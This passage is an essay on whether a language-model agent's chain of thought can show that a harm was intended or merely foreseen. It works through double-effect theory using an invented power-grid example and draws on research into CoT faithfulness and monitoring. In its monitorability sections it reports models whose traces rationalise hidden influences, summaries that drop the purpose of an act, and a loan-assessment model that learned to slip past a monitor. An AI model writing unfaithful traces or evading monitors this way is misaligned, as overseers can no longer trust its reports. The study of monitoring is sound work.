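# Whether a model's chain of thought can show that a harm was intended or merely foreseen

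## Double effect, reasoning traces and the question that joins them

The doctrine of double effect, a principle in moral philosophy, holds that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Theologians first developed it for killing in self-defence, and philosophers have since applied it to bombing, abortion and pain relief for the dying. In all these cases the verdict depends on what the agent intended, which an outsider can usually only guess.

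Many large language models write out reasoning before they answer or act, in text that researchers call a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. When an agent built on such a model causes harm, the trace seems to offer a reader something better than a guess about what the agent intended. Whether the reader can find the intention there depends partly on a philosophical question, what it takes to intend a harm, and partly on a technical one, how the text relates to the computation behind the act.

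### The four conditions

Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, gave the doctrine one of its standard modern formulations. Writing in 1949, the Jesuit theologian held that a person may perform an act that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect, provided that four conditions hold at once:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
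3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The second and third together make up an intention condition, which requires that the agent not intend the harm, either as an end or as a means.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the doctrine originally ruled out harm intended as a means. Its usual source is Thomas Aquinas, who wrote in the thirteenth century that one act can have two effects, of which the agent intends only one. Vicente Alonso argued in a 1937 dissertation that Aquinas forbade a defender to will the attacker's death as an end in itself, but allowed him to will it as a means of staying alive. Mangan rejected this reading and pointed out that if it were right, the passage would not contain the principle of double effect. The dispute matters for reading traces because a rule about ultimate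 ends alone would clear every agent whose final goal was good, and it is easy to name a good final goal.

Alison McIntyre's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the usual illustration, a pair of bomber pilots. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Both may kill the same number of people and be equally certain beforehand that they will. Under the doctrine, the terror bomber still acts impermissibly and the tactical bomber permissibly, because only the terror bomber's plan depends on the deaths.

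### What the intention condition leaves open

The tactical bomber's act is not permissible merely because he does not intend the harm he foresees. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McIntyre lists the belief that this is enough to justify causing a harm among the common misreadings of the doctrine. Her counterexample is a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor may sincerely want only to relieve the pain, but that is not nearly a grave enough reason to cause a death, so the act fails on proportionality.

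People who cause harm as a side effect also have a duty to minimise it, which is not explicit in Mangan's list. Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that they must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to do so. This duty is separate from proportionality. A raid on a factory may do enough good to justify the civilian deaths and still be wrong because the pilot could have destroyed the factory at an hour when the streets around it were empty. Customary humanitarian law has similar rules, including a duty to give advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

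An act that fails the intention condition may still be permissible. The traditional Catholic version of the doctrine absolutely prohibits intentionally killing the innocent, but on secular versions, a harm used as a means may only need a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect. A surgeon who amputates a limb to save a life, for example, causes harm as a means but acts rightly. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, go further and deny that intention bears on permissibility in the way the doctrine claims, though they still think it bears on how well the agent deliberated. Traces would therefore still be useful on their view, since a trace is supposed to be a record of deliberation.

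### An agent in charge of the power

The following example and its reasoning traces are invented. A language-model agent controls a town's power grid. A storm has damaged the grid, and the hospital is about to lose power.

In case A, the agent reroutes a power line from a care home to the hospital, and the care home loses power. The trace reads: "The hospital loses power in four minutes, and rerouting line 7 will keep it supplied. The care home is on line 7, so it will go dark."

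In case B, the town has a reserve that feeds only the hospital and is wired to start only when the care home has an outage. The agent cuts the care home's supply. The trace reads: "The hospital loses power in four minutes, and the reserve that can feed it starts only when the care home has an outage. I will cut the care home's supply so that the reserve starts."

In both cases the hospital keeps its power, the care home loses power for the same number of hours, and its residents face the same risks. The agent is equally sure of all this in both cases. But in A the outage does nothing for the hospital, which would have kept its power even if the care home had owned a generator, while in B the hospital keeps its power only because the care home loses it. Formal tests of intention build on this difference. In B, however, the reserve responds to the outage and not to anyone's suffering, so an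 agent might claim to intend the outage without intending the suffering. Philosophers call this difficulty the closeness problem.

The other conditions apply to both cases. If the hospital's own generators could have powered it through the night, there was no grave enough reason for either outage. If the agent in A could instead have rerouted a line that served an empty car park, it did wrong by leaving the care home dark, although it never intended the outage.

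### Why anyone would look for this in a trace

A monitor, meaning a person or model that reads traces to classify them, will wrongly flag case A and many defensible decisions about scarce beds, money or electricity if it flags every trace that mentions a foreseen harm. If it accepts a good cause as sufficient justification, it will wrongly clear case B, whose trace opens with the hospital. The intention condition is meant to distinguish a principled trade-off from a harm that the agent excuses by citing a good cause.

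Existing schemes for reading traces offer partial help. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark that labels reasoning traces sentence by sentence, classes ethical deliberation as neutral, so a sentence in which the model weighs whether to proceed does not count as harmful. Those labels concern models deciding how to respond to risky requests, so applying them to an agent that trades one harm against another is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

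*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate computers, is a closer precedent. Under its instructions, the evaluator examines the agent's trace and decides whether a harmful behaviour was an "intended goal" or a mistake on the way to a benign one. Case A fits neither description, because the agent foresaw the outage and accepted it without making it a goal. Case B is also hard to classify, because the agent planned the outage, but only for what it would trigger. The distinction may work well for its original purpose of separating bad aims from weak capabilities, but it was not designed for double effect.

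Work on machines and the doctrine of double effect is older than reasoning traces. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, called for science and engineering that would let a machine compute the doctrine's verdicts quickly. In that project the machine applies the doctrine to a dilemma it faces, whereas the reader of a trace must work out from the text what an agent intended when it acted.

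### Raw traces and summaries

In a simple case, a reasoning trace looks like a student's working on a maths problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes down Pythagoras's theorem, calculates that the third side is 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Developers train newer reasoning models to produce this kind of text at length before acting.

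The way reasoning traces are trained is one reason to hope that they will reveal intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that developers typically reward the final result and do not directly supervise the trace. The trace may therefore contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an "intent to misbehave". The paper reports that misbehaving models often write phrases like "Let's sabotage". An agent that writes this has stated a bad aim, but the agent in case B states a good one, and only the connection between two clauses of its trace counts against it.

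Small connections of that kind can easily be lost before they reach the reader, because many users never see the raw trace, the text the model itself generated. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, the visible thinking text is a summary written by a different model, and no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Many recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return no thinking text by default.

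Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this, but the power example shows how a small omission could mislead a reader. Suppose a summariser turned the trace of case B into this: "I will cut the care home's supply and bring up the reserve, which keeps the hospital running. The care home will be without power while this lasts." Every statement in it is true, but a reader would probably assume that the cut freed some capacity for the hospital, and would group case B with case A.

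### Faithfulness, completeness and monitorability

Even a raw trace may not match the computation that produced the model's answer or action. Faithfulness is the degree to which it does. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) treat a trace as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the trace, and unfaithful when that influence bypasses it. In an unfaithful case described by Barez and colleagues, the triangle problem includes a false hint that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32, and a model may change its answer to 32 without mentioning where the number came from. The written steps are then a rationalisation, a justification that did not produce the choice it is offered to explain.

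Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down further. The steps in a trace must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, and the trace must be complete. A complete trace discloses every critical factor behind the act, but not necessarily every internal computation. Barez and colleagues also ask for sound reasoning, but less strictly, because a model's actual reasoning can be bad.

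Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, don't count every omission as unfaithfulness. They treat a trace as a compressed account and think it unreasonable to expect it to include every influential factor. They consider it detailed enough if an observer can use it to reproduce the model's prediction. That standard is sensible for many purposes but too weak for double effect. The shortened text of case B would let an observer predict exactly which switch the agent throws. It leaves out only the purpose of the outage, but that is enough to reverse the verdict.

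In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) follow Guan and colleagues in defining monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". Monitorability therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. The property may be an outcome (did the agent cheat?), a process (which steps did it take?) or an influence (why did it act?). Intention belongs in the last category. This is a problem for monitoring intention, because Bürger and colleagues found traces that left out an influential factor even where the model could not have reached its answer without writing a trace.

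*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) presents monitorability as a more concrete goal than faithfulness. A trace can have either property without the other. Li and colleagues gave a jury of language models some computer code, another model's security analysis of it and the reference answer. They had some causal evidence that the analysing model's internal representation of a vulnerability affected its verdicts. The jury nevertheless graded the analyses of one model, DeepSeek-14B, correctly only 42% of the time, when always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. In a second study, a monitor given a set of 22 cases identified every answer that a false appeal to authority had swayed, but a rule that used only the final answers did equally well. In the power example, an engineer who knows the town's wiring could likewise tell A from B by the switching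 commands, so that engineer's correct verdict would be no evidence that the trace had helped.

### From trace to verdict

Li and colleagues describe oversight as a chain from model to trace to output to monitor. On their standard an auditor may draw a conclusion outright only if evidence supports every link it needs, and where the auditor has merely assumed a link, the conclusion stays conditional. A reader who wants to get from the two sentences of case B to the verdict that the agent intended a harm has to establish several things:

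1. A test of intention that separates B from A.
2. A principled limit on how narrowly the agent may describe its plan, so that "I intended the outage, not the harm" either succeeds or fails for a reason.
3. Grounds for thinking that the reasons in the trace drove the switching, that no critical reason is missing, and that any moral language in it did not arrive after the choice.
4. Some assurance that the reader, human or machine, classifies such traces correctly.
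5. Evidence from outside the trace, such as the agent's behaviour when the wiring changes or the model's internal states, wherever the text leaves the matter open.

The first two are philosophical, and the standard for oversight claims does not supply them. Under that standard, an auditor starts by defining the target property, but double effect has no settled definition to use. Mangan himself conceded that moralists often reach opposite conclusions about identical cases. The remaining three are empirical, but no study seems to have tested them with double effect's distinction between intended and foreseen harm as the target. The existing experiments concern planted hints, medical diagnoses, insecure code and the like, so we can only infer from their results how an agent like the one in case B would behave.

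## What makes a harm intended rather than foreseen

A monitor reading the two power-grid traces needs a test that classifies the outage in case B as intended and the outage in case A as merely foreseen. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, each requiring different evidence from the trace. One depends on the agent's reasons, another on the further planning that an intention sets off, and a third on what the agent would have done if its choice had made no difference to the harm.

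### Anscombe's question

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the agent can reply "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary. It does apply if the reply is "For no particular reason", so a person who doodles during a phone call still doodles intentionally.

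The same behaviour can be described in many ways, and an agent may act intentionally under only some of those descriptions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who can intentionally strike a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally strike his father.

Anscombe's main example is a man working the handle of a pump who knows that the water is poisonous. Asked why he is moving his arm up and down, he could answer that he is pumping water. Asked why again, he could say that he is filling the house's supply, and then that he is poisoning the people inside. Each answer redescribes what he is doing and gives the intention behind the description before it. Anscombe then changes the story so that the man still knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. He has given no reason for poisoning anyone, so by her criterion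 he does not poison them intentionally. But she then asks whether people can settle what they intend just by what they say about it.

In case A, the trace answers the question "Why did you reroute line 7?" (to keep the hospital supplied) but not "Why did you black out the care home?", because it mentions the outage only as something that will happen. In case B, the trace does give a reason for the outage. The agent cuts the supply to start the reserve and starts the reserve to power the hospital, so the outage is a necessary step in its plan. The wording differs only slightly. Both traces contain the word "so", but "so it will go dark" reports a consequence and "so that the reserve starts" gives a purpose.

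A monitor should not expect to find a sentence like "I intend the outage". Anscombe thought it absurd to set out practical reasoning in full. She held that the point of doing so is to describe an order among reasons, whatever went on in the agent's mind. The trace of case B has that order without the word "intend". For the same reason, a sentence such as "the outage is regrettable and not my aim" would not clear the agent, and the man at the pump could have written a similar one.

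Anscombe also gives a way to check a claimed purpose. An agent cannot do one thing in order to achieve another while believing that the first won't lead to the second. Suppose the trace in case B gives starting the reserve as the reason for cutting the supply, and someone then convinces the agent that engineers dismantled the reserve last week. If the agent would still cut the supply, starting the reserve was not its reason, or not its only one. A single night's trace will rarely contain such a check, because usually nobody challenges the agent while it is working.

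Another of her examples distinguishes two kinds of document that a trace could resemble. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man comes home with margarine when his list has butter on it, he made the mistake in the shop, but if the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the detective's notes. A reader who looks for intentions in a trace assumes that it guides the agent's actions, as the list guides the man's purchases. If the trace has no influence on those actions, it is at best a record like the detective's, and the reader needs some reason to believe it is accurate.

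### Intention as part of a plan

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. As Roughley summarises the theory in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, a rational agent that intends something should work out how to bring it about, avoid forming intentions that conflict with it, and try to achieve it. The agent need not do any of this for a side effect it merely expects.

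In Bratman's version of the two bombers, which Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces at length, the counterpart to the tactical bomber is called Strategic Bomber. He knows that the raid will kill the children in a school next to the target, and he has "worried a lot" about it. He weighs the deaths against the benefit of the raid, but he doesn't try to work out how to cause them. So when reading a trace, the kind of thinking about a harm matters more than the amount. A long passage about a harm is not evidence that the agent intended it, and may be evidence that the agent didn't.

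Adding three complications to the power example shows the three roles. Suppose the care home has a battery that takes over when the supply fails. In case A this is good news, but in case B the battery prevents the outage that should have started the reserve, so the agent now has to work out how to stop the battery. Next, a technician offers to park a mobile generator at the care home. The agent in A can accept, while the agent in B must refuse or find another plan. Finally, suppose the care home's supply comes back by itself. The agent in A has no reason to do anything as long as the hospital stays on, but the agent in B will cut the supply again if the reserve needs the outage to continue. The trace in case B would contain sentences about keeping the care home dark, and those would be much stronger evidence of intent than the words "so that".

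The original two-sentence traces contain nothing like this because nothing went wrong. Bratman's roles are dispositions that become visible only when there is an obstacle or a conflict. Traces from long agent runs should therefore suit this test better than traces from short ones.

Bratman denies that someone who chooses two things together must intend both. Roughley agrees that the agent need not intend each one separately, but argues that the agent intends the package. The agent aims at whatever it sees as the reason for choosing the package and accepts the rest. Roughley's example is Gill, who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks an awful hangover. She chose an evening that included that risk, so she has done more than predict the hangover, though she does not aim at it.

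This seems right about case A. The agent chose "hospital on, care home dark" as a single package, so a monitor should record that it accepted the harm, not just that it predicted it. Roughley's criterion is less useful for case B if a monitor applies it only to the package as a whole, because the agent chose that package for the sake of the hospital too. The monitor must also check whether the harm was a means. On Roughley's account, an agent intends a means because it believes the means to be a causal condition of something else it intends, and the outage in case B fits that description.

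### The counterfactual test

*Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* suggests asking whether the action would have failed if the harm had not happened. A woman who is certain that her action will cause a death as a side effect does not intend the death, because her action would not fail if nobody died. (The law can still treat near-certain effects as intended, under the separate notion of oblique intention.) If the care home had stayed lit, rerouting line 7 would still have been a complete success, whereas cutting the supply in case B would have been useless.

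Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention mathematically, using a similar idea, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would not have performed the action had the action made no difference to that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done, they assume that it maximises expected utility, given its probabilities for how the world might work and its utilities for complete outcomes, and they compare its action with a chosen set of alternatives.

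Their Definition 4.4 concerns an agent that does *a* and a set of variables *O*, such as whether the hospital has power. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if *O* is contained in some set *O′* that meets two requirements:

- (a) If the variables in *O′* were going to take the values that *a* would give them anyway, some alternative would be at least as good as *a*.
- (b) No smaller part of *O′* has that property.

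In other words, once everything in *O′* is secure, the agent has no further motive to do *a*, and *O′* contains nothing superfluous.

In slightly simplified notation, let *s* range over the causal settings that the agent considers possible, with probabilities Pr(*s*). Let U(*s*; *a*) be the utility of the world that results from *a* in setting *s*. Let U(*s*; *a′*, *O′*←*a*) be the utility of doing *a′* instead while the variables in *O′* keep the values that *a* would have given them. REF(*a*) is the reference set, meaning the alternatives used for comparison. The agent intends to affect *O* if and only if there is a set *O′* ⊇ *O* such that:

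(a) Σₛ Pr(*s*) U(*s*; *a*) ≤ max over *a′* ∈ REF(*a*) of Σₛ Pr(*s*) U(*s*; *a′*, *O′*←*a*)

(b) for every strict subset *O″* of *O′*, Σₛ Pr(*s*) U(*s*; *a*) > max over *a′* ∈ REF(*a*) of Σₛ Pr(*s*) U(*s*; *a′*, *O″*←*a*)

To apply this to case A, suppose the agent is certain about the wiring, so we can ignore probabilities, and its only alternative to rerouting is to do nothing. Suppose also that it loses 5 units of utility if the hospital goes dark, 1 for the harm at the care home and 0.1 for the effort of switching. Rerouting scores −1.1 and doing nothing scores −5, so the agent reroutes. The next step in the test is to calculate how doing nothing would score if some of the results of rerouting were going to happen regardless.

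| Results that happen regardless | Score for doing nothing | At least as good as −1.1? |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | No |
| Hospital has power | 0 | Yes |
| Care home suffers harm | −6 | No |
| Both | −1 | Yes |

If the hospital were going to have power anyway, the agent would do better to leave the switches alone, so it intends the hospital to have power. If the care home were going to be harmed anyway but the hospital's power still depended on the agent, doing nothing would score −6 because the hospital would lose power too. The agent would still reroute, so harming the care home was not part of its motive.

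The bottom row shows why the definition needs requirement (b). When both results are secure, doing nothing scores 0.1 higher because the agent saves the effort of switching. Requirement (a) alone would therefore count the harm as intended, but requirement (b) rules this out because securing the hospital's power is enough by itself.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need larger sets, despite this trouble, to handle agents with more than one motive. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he wants them both dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Under a test that considers each death separately, he would therefore intend neither. He loses his motive only if both deaths are certain without the bomb, so under the definition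 he intends both.

The Louis example can be adapted to the power grid by keeping everything in case A the same, except that the agent gains 1 unit from the care home's harm instead of losing 1. Rerouting scores 0.9. Doing nothing scores 0 if only the hospital's power is guaranteed, −4 if only the harm is guaranteed, and 1 if both are. Doing nothing is as good as rerouting only when both are guaranteed, so this agent intends the harm as well as the power. It gives the same command as the agent in case A, and every sentence in that agent's trace is also true of its situation.

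### What the calculation takes from outside the trace

That trace contains the causal beliefs needed for the calculation, but not the agent's utilities. A reader can infer a little about them from the choice, because an agent that maximises utility and reroutes must prefer the combined results of rerouting to those of doing nothing. But the agent could have that preference whether it counts the harm to the care home as a loss of 1 or a gain of 1, and the two values lead to opposite verdicts on whether the harm was intended. A further sentence such as "I will restore the care home as soon as the hospital's generator is running" would suggest that the harm was merely foreseen, provided that the agent meant it.

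The trace also leaves out the alternatives, which can change what counts as intended just as much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone choosing between two jobs that each pay $1,000. One would impress his girlfriend and the other would please his parents. He takes the first. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

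Something similar can happen on the grid. Suppose that the agent could also have rerouted a line serving an empty car park, but that this would have taken many more steps and 2 units of effort. If the reference set contains only that option, the agent does not count as intending to power the hospital, since rerouting either line would have done so. It intends only to save effort by choosing line 7. A reader of the trace could not know that the agent blacked out a care home for this reason without knowing about the car park.

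Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest some principled choices for the reference set, such as the default action or the option that society regards as moral. They accept that people may disagree about the right model. People can also disagree about its variables. In case B, the verdict depends on whether the outage and the residents' suffering count as one variable or two.

Roughley objects to relying on counterfactuals. In other circumstances Gill would choose neither to have a hangover nor to get drunk, but that does not change what she chose now. The objection works well against vague appeals to what an agent would have preferred. It has less force against Definition 4.4, which keeps the agent's beliefs and values fixed and changes only whether the act affects a given outcome. Applying the definition requires already knowing those beliefs and values. With an AI agent, an experimenter may be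 able to change whether the act affects the outcome and run the case again, and Ward and colleagues have built behavioural tests for language models on this idea.

### Intentions written into the system

A designer can avoid much of this inference by making an agent's intentions explicit. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* uses a logic in which the formula **I**(*a*, *t*, φ) means that agent *a* intends at time *t* that φ should hold. The program checks an action against the doctrine by trying to prove statements from a set of formulas that include what the agent knows about the world. The action can pass only if there is a proof that the agent intends at least one good effect and no proof that it intends any bad effect.

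A separate condition covers whether the bad effect was a means to the good one. The program deletes every formula that mentions the things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether it can still derive the good effect. If it cannot, the bad effect was a means. In case B, deleting everything about the care home would also delete the rule that starts the reserve, so the program could no longer derive that the hospital has power. In case A, it could still derive this from line 7. The definition separates these two cases, though Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call it "far from perfect" and note that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve some of the same objects.

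They offer their system for building new machines and for checking existing ones, including neural networks, as long as the machine "exposes a few parameters" that the checker needs. A language model's trace is made of English sentences, so someone would have to translate "I will cut the care home's supply so that the reserve starts" into formulas, and decide whether φ stands for a switch opening, a building going dark or people coming to harm. That translation requires the interpretation that the logic was supposed to make unnecessary.

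The condition on bad effects creates a further risk if the formulas come from a trace. An agent meets this condition when there is no proof of a bad intention, which is reasonable if the designer has listed all the agent's intentions. But a trace may leave some out, so an agent that wanted the care home to suffer and did not write this down would meet this condition.

### Whether a model has intentions at all

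All these tests presuppose an agent with reasons, plans or preferences. Many people doubt that a language model has any.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind defend a functional view of beliefs and goals. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, under which a system has a belief or goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief or goal. The system need not be conscious or contain an internal sentence that expresses the belief. People already apply this view to chatbots when they conclude that a model "thinks" they are using one software tool, correct it, and get better results.

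Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law has long treated intent in this way. In one American case, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm claimed that he had been joking, but the court held him to what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. They also report an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a small web service while files went missing, permissions failed and settings became corrupted. Across 50 trials the agent never switched to a different goal, and it almost never just repeated a command that had failed. This behavior is close to what Bratman's theory requires of someone who intends a result. But the agent's goal came from its instructions, and the experiment could not show whether the agent treated a harm as a means or as a side effect.

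*AI and World Models (2026)* rejects such talk, arguing that a language model does not believe or prefer anything because only digital electronics happens inside the computer. That doesn't follow, since a complete account of a person's brain in terms of cells and chemistry would not show that the person intends nothing. The paper also accepts as accurate a model's statement that it has no awareness or subjective intentions. But developers can train a model to produce that statement or its opposite, so the statement deserves no more trust than a line in a trace where the model denies wanting to do harm.

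*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* makes a more careful sceptical argument. Grindrod proposes that a model's words refer to things in the world because the model exploits a mapping between those things and its internal states. The paper argues that even if this is true, it does not follow that the model performs the mapping intentionally. It finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the forms of agency people attribute to them. A monitor could therefore read a trace in which the words "care home" refer to a real building, and the sentence containing them is true, even though no agent meant to black the building out.

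Smith and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which remains even if we accept their functional view. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can be fairly confident about what animals desire, since most want to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can infer their beliefs from their actions. With language models, we are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two would explain the same action.

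Suppose that the agent in case A is wrong about the wiring and believes that the outage itself will start a reserve for the hospital. It gives the same command as before and gets the same result, but now it uses the outage as a means. Someone watching only the switches could not tell the two cases apart. Philosophers avoid this problem by stipulating what their characters think, though Di Nucci argues in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* that even the standard story of the two bombers does not fully determine their psychology. A monitor cannot stipulate what a model believes. A trace could supply the missing beliefs, but only if it is a reliable guide to them. Smith and colleagues add that a model's beliefs shift easily with its context, and that a model may treat a described situation as an invitation to play a role.

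A model may also cause harm without having a plan. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may have a theory about its owner's beliefs, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. They discuss a model that another research group trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. It may have planned to influence the decision without alerting the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex, which Smith and colleagues think is more likely in such a narrow setting. The applicants are just as badly off either way, but if it was a reflex, there is no useful answer to whether the model intended the harsh wording as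 a means.

A reader who accepts only the functional notion can still distinguish A from B. On this notion, "the agent in B intends the outage" means that treating the outage as part of the agent's plan predicts what it will do. It will refuse the mobile generator, work around the battery and leave the supply alone if the reserve is broken. The agent in A will do none of this. These predictions can be true or false of a system whether or not it has conscious experience.

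The moral conclusions are harder to carry over. Roughley separates two claims that defenders of double effect often treat as one: that merely accepting a harm, rather than aiming at it, counts in favour of the act's permissibility, and that it reduces the agent's responsibility for breaking a moral rule. A functional reading of a trace might support a rule against carrying out plans in which a harm is a means, which resembles the claim about permissibility. The rule need not imply that the agent is to blame, and Gervais and Nay would place legal responsibility with the people and companies behind the agent. However, Roughley rejects both claims, so such a rule needs an independent argument.

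The functional notion also has limited precision. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who realises at the office that he has left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. The agent in case B may be in a similar position. Its behaviour can show that the plan requires the care home's supply to fail, but still leave open whether it intended the residents' distress, the dark building or only the signal that starts the reserve.

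## How redescription can remove the harm from the intention

The agent in case B could truthfully say that it needed the care home's supply to fail but needed nothing from the residents. Philosophers have collected cases in which an answer like this seems absurd, yet it passes the usual tests of intention.

### Cavers, surgeons and bombers

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagines a party of cavers who let a fat man lead the way out. He gets stuck in the mouth of the cave, floodwater is rising behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. They might use it and then explain, "We didn't want to kill him … only to blow him into small pieces". Foot believed that defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to say where to draw the line. If they count anything very close to what an agent literally aims at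 as part of the aim, they have to define "close".

Her story is a comic version of a disputed case in childbirth. In some labours the woman will die unless a surgeon crushes the child's skull in a craniotomy. Catholic moralists who used the doctrine forbade this as an intended killing, yet allowed a surgeon to remove a woman's womb when the fetus inside would die as a result. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the child's death is not strictly a means of saving the mother, because the surgeon only needs to make the skull smaller, and the operation would work just as well if the child somehow lived. Foot conceded that Hart's reading fits the doctrine's wording, but thought it would make nonsense of the doctrine. Some critics have since argued that the death is a side effect in both operations, and others that it is part of the means in both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia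 of Philosophy, no clear resolution has emerged.

Redescription can also remove the harm from the intention in the footbridge case, where someone pushes a man off a bridge so that his body stops a trolley that would have killed five people. Philosophers usually assume that the pusher intends the man's death. In *Closeness, conscience, and best interests*, Black quotes Ralph Wedgwood's argument that the pusher intends only a collision. If the man miraculously survived, the pusher's intentions would not require any further step to make sure he died. On Bratman's account of planning, the death is also unintended, because the pusher does not need to plan for it.

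In *Morality and Consequences*, lectures published in 1981, Bennett applies the argument to the terror bomber, the doctrine's standard example of a bad intention. He starts by asking whether each bomber would have been less likely to go through with his raid if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else the bomber is supposed to believe. If his other beliefs stay the same, the terror bomber still expects the raid to lower morale, and he goes ahead. If the bombers may also reason backwards from "no deaths" to its causes, the tactical bomber will infer that the factory survived, and both will call off their raids. Bennett therefore lets them reason only forwards, from "no deaths" to the absence of whatever the deaths would have caused. Only the terror bomber then loses his motive.

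Bennett argues that even the terror bomber does not intend the civilians' deaths. The bomber needs their bodies to be inoperative only for long enough that people believe they are dead and the war ends sooner. If the civilians all got up afterwards and went home, the plan would have worked just as well. Bennett holds that someone who intends a combination of things must intend each part of it. Death includes the bodies staying inoperative forever, and the bomber has no use for that part. In the same way, an arsonist intends a building to be cinders only until the insurance company pays.

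Bennett considers these results absurd and tries to avoid them. Refusing to split a permanent change into "for a while" and "after that" would not work in every case, because he thinks the split is correct for a politician who breaks up a trade union so that it cannot call a strike in December. The politician is sure that the union will never recover, but he only needs it out of action for that month, so it seems natural to say that he didn't intend it to stay broken up afterwards. The certainty that the dead will stay dead doesn't help either, because double effect requires that an agent can be certain of an effect without intending it. Bennett also rejects the reply that crushing the child's skull is the same action as killing the child. Even if it is, a man who intentionally pulls a trigger and thereby kills his wife may not have intended to kill her.

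Bennett's division by time would also work on the power grid. Suppose that the reserve keeps running once started, and that the switch to the care home, once open, stays open until a repair crew arrives. The agent then needs the care home to be without power for perhaps ten seconds. The remaining hours without power, which do nearly all the harm, become a side effect.

McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls this the narrow conception of an intended means, on which the agent may intend only what it believes is minimally necessary for its end. He points out that the terror bomber would still have got his surrender if the civilians had hidden in deep shelters without their government's knowledge. Plans rarely strictly require a death, so on this conception the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive".

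Widening the intention to include whatever is close also has a drawback. In another of McMahan's cases, a person's only defence against a would-be killer is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. The defender plausibly intends to stop the attacker but not to kill him, and Aquinas's view of self-defence relies on that possibility. But if killing people is too close to making them seem dead to count as unintended, then killing the attacker is presumably also too close to stopping him.

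Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, treat the cavers, the craniotomy and Bennett's bomber as a single problem. Defenders of the doctrine count the resulting harm as intended because it is so close to what the agent strictly intends, but Fischer, Ravizza and Copp find this notion of closeness obscure. Their paper opens with a saying from the Talmud that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then say you're not responsible for its death. The saying is about responsibility, though, and someone who cuts off the head to get a cleaner shape is fully responsible for the death but hasn't obviously intended it.

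### The loop trolley and the power grid

The problem also arises for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if, roughly, it would have no motive to act if that outcome were going to happen anyway. In their loop trolley example, a trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track that rejoins the main track before reaching them. The trolley would hit a man on the side track, which would stop it. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in this case than when the side track doesn't rejoin the main track.

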